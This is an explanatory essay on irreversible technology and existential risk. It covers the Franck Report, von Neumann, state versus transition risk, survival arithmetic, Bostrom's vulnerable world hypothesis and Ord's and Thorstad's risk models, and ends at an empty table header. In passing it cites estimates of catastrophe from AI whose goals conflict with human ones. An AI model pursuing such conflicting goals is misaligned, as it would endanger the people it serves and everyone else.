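# Irreversibility and Narrowing Windows in Technological Development

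## What it means for technological progress to be irreversible

Technological progress is irreversible when people cannot undo it, or when undoing it would take so much money, effort or time that nobody is likely to do it. Most inventions are irreversible. A country may stop making something, but the knowledge of how to make it usually survives in books, in old examples and among people elsewhere. This is good when the invention is spectacles or vaccines. It is a problem when a civilisation learns to do something that could ruin it, because the ability will remain indefinitely and the way people handle it in the first few years may affect everything afterwards.

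Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) in June 1945, a few weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb. The report considered three ways the United States might stay safe without an international agreement, and rejected all of them. Secrecy would fail because physicists everywhere knew the basic facts, and Soviet scientists could "retrace our steps within a few years" whatever the Americans hid. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had large deposits of its own. Outproducing every rival would give the United States more and better bombs, but no protection against a surprise attack. The committee guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its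 first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The committee also thought that this weapon differed from earlier ones because scientists, who had often found defences against the weapons they created, could not promise one this time. How the world first learned of the bomb might also be "fateful", since an attack on Japan without warning could destroy the trust that any later agreement would need. Franck and his colleagues therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, but the government did not take their advice. They did not believe that people must use whatever they invent. The United States had large stocks of poison gas but had not used them, and polls suggested that the public opposed using them. Governments could still choose how many atomic bombs to build and whether to drop them, even though nobody could withdraw the knowledge of how to build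 one.

### Four claims that writers run together

The committee's reasoning contains several ideas that later discussions of technology and risk tend to treat as one. There are four claims to keep apart:

- People do not undo inventions.
- Inventions come in a fixed order, each needed for the next.
- Each step leaves a smaller margin for error, so that a civilisation can make fewer or smaller mistakes with its newest technology and still recover.
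- Early outcomes determine later ones.

Any of these can be true while the other three are false. For example, the safety pin and the paper clip will probably never disappear, but either could have been invented first, neither leaves less room for mistakes, and later technology would look much the same whichever came first.

Technologies could arise in a fixed order without being permanent. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* recounts Aristotle's belief that people had probably developed each art and science as far as it would go and then lost it again, infinitely many times. If we add the assumption that they recovered the arts in the same order each time, inventions would follow a strict sequence, but none would last, no cycle would be more dangerous than the one before, and nothing that happened in one cycle would affect the next.

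Explaining a shrinking margin doesn't require a grand theory of history either. As a town moves its water pumps, heating and telephones onto a single power line, the longest outage it can tolerate gets shorter. This happens even though the town could move them back, and could have moved them in any order with the same result.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave the best-known account of how early outcomes determine later ones. He wrote that if one could "run the tape again" for evolution, a small accident in Africa might eliminate the human line, and many plausible replays would never produce a mind like ours. In his account, life does not have to advance through fixed stages, and outcomes are not permanent, since most species go extinct. Later accidents also need not do more damage than earlier ones.

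Franck's committee accepted three of the four claims and did not need the claim that inventions come in a fixed order. Stage models do need it, because in them technology or society passes through a set sequence of levels, each required for the next. The idea that inventions come in a fixed order is hard to reconcile with the idea that their order matters, though it is easy to move from the first to the second. If the order were fixed, nobody could change it, and there would be little use in asking which order is safest.

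Someone can think that the order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal without thinking that technology leaves less and less room for mistakes in the long run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay written in reply, assumes that a civilisation which discovered every possible technology at once, including ideas about coordination, would be safe. On that assumption, only certain orderings are dangerous. The margin for error may shrink for a while, for instance if engineered pathogens arrive before good vaccines, and widen again once the remedy comes.

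### Hazard rates, and two kinds of risk

Whether the margin is shrinking is a question about probabilities over time, and it takes a little notation to state it properly. The usual worst case is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic analysis of how technological progress affects such risks, work with the hazard rate, written δ. This is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The probability of surviving to date t is then the exponential of minus the hazard added up to that date:

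S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

The cumulative risk, X, is the hazard added up over all future time, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). That chance is above zero only if X is finite. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is about 37% over a thousand years and about one in 22,000 over ten thousand. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, X is about 0.14, and the chance of surviving forever is about 87%.

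The hazard can be a state risk, which lasts as long as a civilisation stays at a given level of technology, or a transition risk, which comes from developing something new, however long the civilisation then stays there. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It gives asteroids as an example of state risk, since without a way to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Waiting adds to a state risk but generally not to a transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples of transition risk are work in a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI system whose impact is unknown but immediate.

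A reader's comment in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* contains a good test for distinguishing state risk from transition risk. Suppose that growth halted for a thousand years. If the danger lies in what people already know how to do (state risk), the hazard stays the same and the risk accumulates. If it lies in making new discoveries (transition risk), the hazard drops to nearly zero. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations, permanent stagnation likewise leaves a constant hazard under pure state risk, which makes eventual catastrophe certain, while under pure transition risk the hazard is zero whenever progress stops.

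A single technology can carry both risks. An experiment that creates a dangerous virus poses a transition risk while it is under way, and publishing the method creates a state risk that remains afterwards. Nuclear weapons now look mostly like a state risk, since the danger continues every year that the arsenals exist. How much of the total risk is of each kind is a matter of judgement, and much advice depends on it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on part of Bostrom's book, Bostrom thinks the state risks of the world before advanced AI are low compared with the transition risk from AI itself, which is a large part of why he finds fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

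### Three invented sequences

Where risk comes in separate steps, a product takes the place of the exponential. If the chance of catastrophe at step i is pᵢ, given survival up to then, the chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With infinitely many steps, this product stays above zero only if the p's have a finite sum and none of them equals 1. This is because 1 − p is very close to e^(−p) when p is small, so multiplying the factors amounts to adding the risks, as in the formula for X.

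Imaginary civilisations can face different patterns of risk. One faces a 2% risk at every step. A second starts at 0.1%, and its risk doubles with each step. A third starts at 10%, and its risk halves with each step.

| Risk at each step | Survival after 5 steps | After 7 | After 10 | If the steps never end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every time | 90% | 87% | 82% | 0% |
| 0.1%, doubling | 97% | 88% | 28% | An eleventh doubling step is impossible: the risk would pass 100% |
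| 10%, halving | 82% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The civilisation whose risk halves at each step starts with a hundred times the risk of the one whose risk doubles, but it is almost three times as likely to survive ten steps. The doubling civilisation is the most likely of the three to have survived after each of the first seven steps. After the eighth, its chance of having survived is 77%, the lowest of the three. Judging the civilisations by their early record or their starting risk would therefore favour the one least likely to survive all ten steps.

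So over many steps, the trend in risk matters more than today's level. Today's level still matters for the people alive today, since the civilisation whose risk halves at each step faces more than half of its total risk at the first. A downward trend is not enough for long-run survival unless the risk falls fast enough for the sum of the risks over all steps to stay finite. If the risk starts at one in ten and then falls to one in eleven, one in twelve and so on, the chance of survival is 47% after ten steps and 8% after a hundred, and it keeps falling towards zero.

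These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real p's. The arithmetic also treats every step as either fatal or harmless, but a civilisation might survive a step damaged, with worse odds at the next one, or in a condition it would never have chosen. Each p can depend on what happened at earlier steps, so the p's cannot all be fixed in advance.

### Where the idea came from

Worry about shrinking margins predates this arithmetic. John von Neumann (1955) described it early and unusually completely in *Can we survive technology?*. Von Neumann, a mathematician and member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote the essay for a *Fortune* magazine series on what America would be like in 1980. The Free Press describes the other contributors as mostly cheerful.

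Von Neumann argued that because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, faster machines and communications did less to shorten tasks than to spread them over a larger area. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, new territory and wider political units absorbed the tensions that technology created. He called this room to expand a "safety factor". By 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to stand alone as military units, and nuclear weapons were about to make every country too small. The expansion had reached the limits of the earth.

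Von Neumann thought that banning the worst technologies would not help. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that attempts to separate them fail, and even military secrecy lasts "perhaps half a decade". A ban would reward whoever broke it, so it would need worldwide enforcement, and a body strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the world had already solved its political problems. Prohibition also went against the spirit of the industrial age, and he expected people to accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

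That remedy is less comforting than it sounds because, as the product above shows, a long enough sequence of decisions will almost certainly include a fatal mistake if each carries the same small chance of one. Von Neumann assigned no probabilities. He took some hope from the fact that humanity had come through similar tests before, but survivors could say this however bad their odds had been. Several of his forecasts failed. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and expected deliberate control of the climate in about the same time. He had warned that most first guesses about the effects of technology are wrong. His argument about space does not depend on those forecasts, but it concerns a margin that had already gone by 1955 and gives no rate at which things should get worse from there.

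The astronomer Carl Sagan later took up the idea that humanity is passing through an especially dangerous period, a "time of perils", and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord made similar claims. Bostrom popularised the term "existential risk" in the early 2000s, and a small research field formed around it. Five views have come out of this work and the criticism of it. Some writers think that if people keep inventing, they will eventually produce a ruinous technology. Others think that the danger is high but temporary, with risks that rise and then fall fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress can lower the total risk, because dangerous technologies already exist and standing still is not safe. Other writers are mainly concerned with what kind of future the survivors get, and hold that early choices will fix it for a very long time.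 Finally, some scholars deny that technology has fixed stages at all, in which case there is no single sequence of steps along which to multiply the risks.

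## The view that invention will eventually produce a ruinous technology

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the fullest case for this view. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which stands for a ruinous technology. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because he doesn't think anyone's technology policy has been especially careful or wise. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, so if the urn holds a black ball and they keep drawing, someone will eventually pull it out.

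Bostrom knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, but other people's inventions have destroyed several. He suggests that European ocean travel and weaponry were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main thought experiment changes one fact about physics. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion.

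Szilard would want to keep this secret. He could not persuade many other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Physics would keep advancing anyway until an inventive student could work out the method. If he persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the government could not explain the ban in public. Physicists who had lost their jobs would speculate about the danger, and some would guess correctly. One might tell a colleague to impress him, and another might publish in protest. Even if no American talked, scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

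A ban on the ingredients would do no better, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, the public might support confiscating these materials after a few cities had been destroyed, with informers, police raids and executions to enforce the rule. In his pessimistic scenario, societies break up into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more, though the survivors still remember how.

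In this story, people behave much as they do now, and only the cost of a bomb has changed. Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. Cities are protected because fissile material is difficult to make. Nobody chose that barrier, and nobody could have relied on it in 1933. The story cannot show that some other technology lacks such a barrier.

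### The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
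- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- Motives vary as widely as they do among people today. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In a population of eight billion, 15% is 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15% at most. But the threshold is still well below existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose it because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change, and he thinks people would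 accept a good deal of surveillance to prevent the destruction of whole regions. He also defines a stronger hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, and an argument for the weaker hypothesis may give little support to this one.

Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not think civilisation would be doomed if it were true, since people could leave the default condition in time.

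### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by what causes the destruction. In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as easy nukes, individuals or small groups can destroy too much too easily. The more damage a single attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still qualify as Type-1. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would last only a few years.

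In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to do the damage. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each strike back after a surprise attack, largely because nobody could reliably find missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side fired first would have escaped relatively unharmed, and two governments that both wanted peace might have gone to war out of fear. People still dispute how close the Cold War came to nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war from the Cuban missile crisis at between a third and a half, while the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low.

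A Type-2b vulnerability comes from many people each doing a little harm. Had the climate been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing might have led to warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C, though no single emitter could have caused it. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1% of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into a habit whose combined effect was ruinous.

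Type-0 covers accidents. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons (range 4 to 8). They had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute, but it did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If the atmosphere could have ignited and their calculations had missed it, life on Earth would have ended in 1945. Bostrom doesn't regard atmospheric ignition as a pure Type-0 case, because fear of a German bomb might have led the Americans to accept a risk they knew about. His clearer example is a particle-accelerator experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists give this a negligible chance, though their analysis could also contain an error.

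A vulnerability opens when someone finds the dangerous method. It closes when protection becomes affordable or when people lose the ability to use the method. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. People can also stabilise the world while a vulnerability is open by changing policing, governance or motives enough to prevent the catastrophe, but the world stays safe only while those changes last.

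### Why a tiny minority could be enough

The Type-1 argument rests on simple arithmetic. If a share p of people would carry out an attack, and N people are able to, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Suppose the share is exactly one in a million, and a single use of some invented pathogen is enough to cause disaster.

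| People able to make it | Expected number willing | Chance that at least one is willing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 specialists | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 trained biologists | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The method becomes easier from the first row to the last, while people become no more violent. If all eight billion people could use it, about 8,000 would be willing, and a police force that caught 99% of them would miss 80. To bring the chance of at least one success below 1%, the police could miss no more than about one in 800,000. They could miss more in the case of easy nukes, because each bomb destroys one city, and 80 lost cities might still fall short of Bostrom's threshold.

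The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people able to make the pathogen are as likely as anyone else to want to use it. Years of training in virology might put off most people who want to kill everybody, and many who tried would fail. If skilled people were a tenth as likely to attack, it would take ten times as many of them to create the same risk. This would delay the danger, perhaps for a long time, but as the method became easier, more people would be able to make the pathogen and the training would no longer filter anyone out.

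### Four routes to safety

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He expects little from the first two.

Halting invention everywhere is unrealistic, and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He prefers narrower restraint, such as discouraging work on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, because cheaper enrichment would remove a barrier to making bombs. He also favours differential technology development, which means changing the timing of technologies so that protective ones arrive before the dangers they reduce. That would not be enough if the protection is much harder to develop than the weapon.

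As for motives, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one destroyer, a thousand or a million. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the residual's old size and its new one. If that number is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, a factor of two covers about 30% of one range, or 10% of the total if there are three ranges and 5% if there are six. Motives matter more in Type-2a cases, where a change of attitude in a few governments could remove most of the danger.

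The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name), a device with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious activity, and officers intervene. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. It could stop a lone attacker but would do little about a government that wants to strike first. Bostrom thinks preventing that would require an institution able to stop any state from using the technology destructively. Guarding against a pathogen that needs only one release would require both surveillance and such an institution, because a single country that declined to watch its citizens would expose everyone else.

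Bostrom doubts that there would be time to take these steps after a specific danger appears. A surveillance system of this kind would take many years to build and an international agreement can take decades, while there might be only days of warning. His main evidence is the Cold War, when both sides knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them but managed only limited disarmament. He mentions one success, the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That did not require rival states to give up their strongest weapons, so the Cold War seems the better guide to Type-2a dangers.

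### Whether a dangerous technology could stay uninvented

According to the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. If this is right, people cannot expect to keep developing technology and never draw the black ball. Sandberg gives several examples in *Differential Technology Development*. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by rotating screw, and helicopters came a few centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it.

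EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* omits the words "important basic" and defines the conjecture as covering every capability that the laws of physics allow. Without those words, the conjecture is hard to believe. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Nielsen also expects most possible technologies to remain undiscovered. Sandberg, however, thinks this objection misses the point, because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation could get a capability if somebody in it wanted to.

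If the conjecture is true, a ban or a moratorium can delay a danger but not prevent it. Sandberg describes the conjecture as in a sense denying path dependence, the idea that later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events, at least over the very long run. A delay can still matter a great deal. Suppose a pathogen would otherwise become easy to make ten years before anyone has a vaccine. Delaying the pathogen by nine years while vaccine research continues shortens the dangerous period to one year, but delaying the vaccine by nine years as well leaves that period at ten years.

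The conjecture is weaker support for the vulnerable world hypothesis than it first appears, because it is about whether people will obtain a capability, whereas a Type-1 vulnerability requires the capability to become cheap and common. People have been able to set off nuclear explosions since 1945, yet only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. Sandberg fills the gap by observing that technological goals have generally become easier to achieve, and for more people. That is a reasonable reading of history, but it is a separate claim and could be false for particular technologies. His examples are also ideas that eventually worked, so they leave out the ones that never will. He still concludes, from the mixed record of attempts to ban technologies, that somebody will eventually develop deadly ones that are cheap and hard to monitor.

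### Why the urn does not imply a shrinking margin

Even if ruin is certain in the end, the margin for error need not be shrinking. Suppose one ball in a thousand is black and the share never changes. Each draw then carries the same risk, which amounts to a constant hazard rate, although the chance of surviving all the draws falls as they continue.

Someone who thinks that the danger is rising must also assume either that the draws are coming faster or that later inventions are more dangerous. At ten inventions a year, this urn carries a risk of about 1% a year, and at a hundred a year it carries almost 10%. If later inventions are more dangerous, the black balls lie deeper in the urn. Bostrom says that a realistic urn would be "highly tubular", because some technologies only become reachable after others. Dangerous inventions could then cluster at the bottom, but the urn's shape is no reason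 to think that they do. Bostrom doesn't need either assumption, since his hypothesis is only that people will reach a devastating capability at some point.

A long run of white balls lowers the estimated chance that the next ball is black, but too slowly to make a civilisation safe. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible share of black balls as equally likely. After n white balls, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next ball is black at 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.1% after a thousand harmless inventions and about 0.01% after ten thousand. The chance of getting through m more draws is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so a civilisation with a thousand white balls behind it has about a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand draws, and its chance of surviving an endless series of draws is zero.

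That bleak result comes from a starting assumption that rules out an urn with no black balls. If that possibility is given some probability, the long-run chance of survival is above zero and rises with every white ball drawn. But past survival is weak evidence, as it was for von Neumann's hope. Nielsen adds that the Earth's long history should not reassure us either, because natural processes have produced very few of the possible arrangements of matter, and those at random, whereas a weapon designer who understands the physics can look where the dangerous ones are likely to be.

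Nielsen also questions the urn analogy because a technology's danger depends on what else exists when it arrives. Fire is much less of a threat to a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. The same invention could therefore be a black ball in one decade and a grey one fifty years later, in which case the urn has no fixed share of black balls.

### Whether the hypothesis says anything testable

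If any fixed share of the balls above zero is black, meaning ruinous technologies, then unlimited draws make ruin certain. The hypothesis also sets no date, so no number of harmless inventions can refute it. A critic could fairly say it is nearly true by construction.

It isn't quite trivial, because the share could be zero. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way. Even a cheap invention that killed everyone would show only that ruin had happened, not that it had been nearly inevitable. He thinks evidence can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible. He contrasts it with a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to arise. He thinks most technology enthusiasts assume the friendly version without arguing for it.

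Nielsen uses an imaginary planet to show how a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. The planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, with each grain protected by a thin layer of oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. Once they had learned enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark, they could set the sand alight. Magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire would spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it holds up, the example shows that a world can be vulnerable despite a long peaceful history, but it is not evidence that the Earth is vulnerable.

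The lack of a date matters more for policy than the lack of a test. A black ball that will turn up within thirty years might justify drastic preparation now, but one that is thirty thousand years away hardly could. There is also little reason to assume that today's loose policing and divided governments would last that long. Bostrom's paper does not estimate which timescale is more likely.

### Whether the cure is worse

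Bostrom lists many ways that surveillance and world government could themselves cause a catastrophe. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and intolerant majorities could use it to suppress unusual ways of living. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal something better. His definition of technology includes institutional designs and ideologies, so a system built to guard against black balls could itself be a black ball.

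He says that the hypothesis gives a reason to build such a system, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, not that the world should build one, all things considered. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance this century of a black ball that only total surveillance could stop, and that the surveillance would work four times in five. It would then remove 8 percentage points of risk. Suppose it also brought a 5% chance of permanent world tyranny. Someone concerned mainly with the long-term future should probably still refuse it, because civilisation could recover from a disaster that killed 15% of humanity, while a permanent tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe.

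Bostrom replies that a system built carefully in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic, and that designers could require several independent parties to approve any use of the system. Nielsen goes further and asks whether surveillance could come with strong guarantees that it protects liberty. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done relatively little harm to individuals. He acknowledges that Apple has no power of life and death over him. A police force that could stop every plotter in the world would need something close to that power, so the comparison is of limited help. Nielsen leaves the design of a safe system to later work.

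### Mapping the urn, and reducing the number of destroyers

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes two measures milder than Bostrom's policy suggestions, which Sears, Manheim, Liedo Fernández and Rueda, and Hobson and Corry had already discussed in published replies. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and begins to regulate only once the danger has arrived. Ćirković would map the possible technologies in advance, as a "tech tree" in a computer game does, then find the dangerous branches and avoid them. He says a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part, by knowing which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail.

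A mechanic, though, has seen thousands of cars break down, while nobody has seen a civilisation break down. The worst surprises may also come from science that doesn't exist yet, as on the magnesium planet. Ćirković answers that experts have often been wrong to call things impossible, and that the burden of proof lies with the sceptic. He admits that this doesn't show the map can be made. Partial maps already exist for particular industries, and even a poor one could help with dangers only a few steps from present knowledge.

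A good map might be dangerous, since it would show potential attackers where to look. Nielsen recounts that the weapon designer Ted Taylor once told an interviewer there was a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he refused to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design.

The map would also fill up with remote possibilities that nobody could rank with confidence. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends that before acting on the possibility of an improbable physics disaster, people try to bound its probability and impact, and look for other hypotheses for which the product of the two is at least as high. This guards against paralysis, but it requires estimating the probabilities of events that have never happened.

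Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he believes produces a significant fraction of it. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character illustrates the idea but is not evidence of how common such people are. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that sought nuclear and biological weapons, developed in a democracy, although Ćirković could reply that his definition of totalitarianism covers ideologies as well as regimes.

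If Bostrom's estimate is right, even halving the residual would remove only a small part of the Type-1 risk. Ćirković's argument is stronger as a warning about Bostrom's own remedy, because heavy surveillance could radicalise some of the people it was meant to stop. In the pathogen example, a system that caught nine attackers in ten but made ten times as many people want to attack would leave the world no safer.

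## The view that the danger is high now but temporary

Some writers accept that humanity can now destroy itself but expect the danger to pass. They think that if people survive the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Humanity would then have a real chance of lasting for millions of years.

Carl Sagan named this period the "time of perils". In a passage that David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, Sagan imagines the same history on many planets. Intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature and quickly gain the power to save and take lives on a huge scale. Some limit what they allow themselves to do and "safely pass through the time of perils", and others perish. In *Pale blue dot*, Sagan adds that the same technology lets a species destroy itself and travel to other planets, so it gains both abilities within a few centuries of each other.

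Parfit (2011), in *On what matters*, wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought humanity was in its "most dangerous and decisive period" but would come through it if people behaved wisely for a few hundred years. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that we do not live at such a hinge. That dispute is mainly about how much influence people have now rather than how much danger they are in, and a century could be very dangerous even if nobody alive in it could do much to help.

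In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord attributes the danger to a growing gap between humanity's power and its wisdom. He calls the situation "unsustainable" and expects that within a few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or lose its long-term potential. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity has never faced a more dangerous period than this one, and that he believes it never will.

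### Ord's estimates

Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he reviewed the largest risks. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much, but he did say whether some of the risks had risen or fallen.

| Source of risk | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next hundred years | Direction by 2024 |
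|---|---|---|
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 | Not discussed |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Total | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

Climate risk had fallen for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower part of the range that scientists had considered, partly because people had acted to reduce them. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. As Ord points out, the narrower estimate showed that the worst outcomes had always been less likely than people feared, but it did not make anyone safer. Nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and because the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in 2026.

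These are one person's judgements. *The Precipice* says that its numbers should show only the right order of magnitude and warns readers not to treat them as completely objective or precise, a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes. Other estimates are also high. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, and the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of civilisational collapse by then at 50%, though a collapse need not be permanent.

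If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten more centuries and under a 3% chance of surviving twenty. Anyone who accepts Ord's figure and hopes for a very long future has to believe the risk will fall.

### Thorstad's challenge

Many people who give high estimates of existential risk also think that reducing it is overwhelmingly important, because so many future lives are at stake. Thorstad argues that the high estimates weaken that case unless the danger is temporary. He starts from a model that Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, the risk of catastrophe is r in every century, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

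V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose that people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f but cannot affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. Because people can reach later centuries only by surviving this one, the expected value of the whole future rises in the same proportion, and the gain is

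f × r/(1 − r) × V

If we substitute the value of V from the first formula, r cancels out and the gain is f·v. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%. When the risk is high, there is more to remove, but the future saved is shorter by the same factor because the risk will still be high in later centuries. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only v.

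Thorstad considers several assumptions that would make the gain larger. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v. If people could somehow cut the risk by a tenth in every future century at once, the gain would be about 0.56v. None of these gains is astronomical, but the first two would be much larger if the risk were lower to begin with.

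The result changes if the danger ends. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and a much lower r′ in every century afterwards. The future is then worth

V = [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)ᴺ × v(1 − r′)/r′

The formula for the gain stays the same, but V can now be very large. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, humanity has a 64% chance of reaching safety, and V is about 641v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.1 × 0.2/0.8 × V, or about 16v. If the 20% risk lasts for twenty centuries, the chance of reaching safety is only 1.2%, and the same cut is worth about 0.39v. If the risk never falls, the cut is worth 0.1v.

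| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
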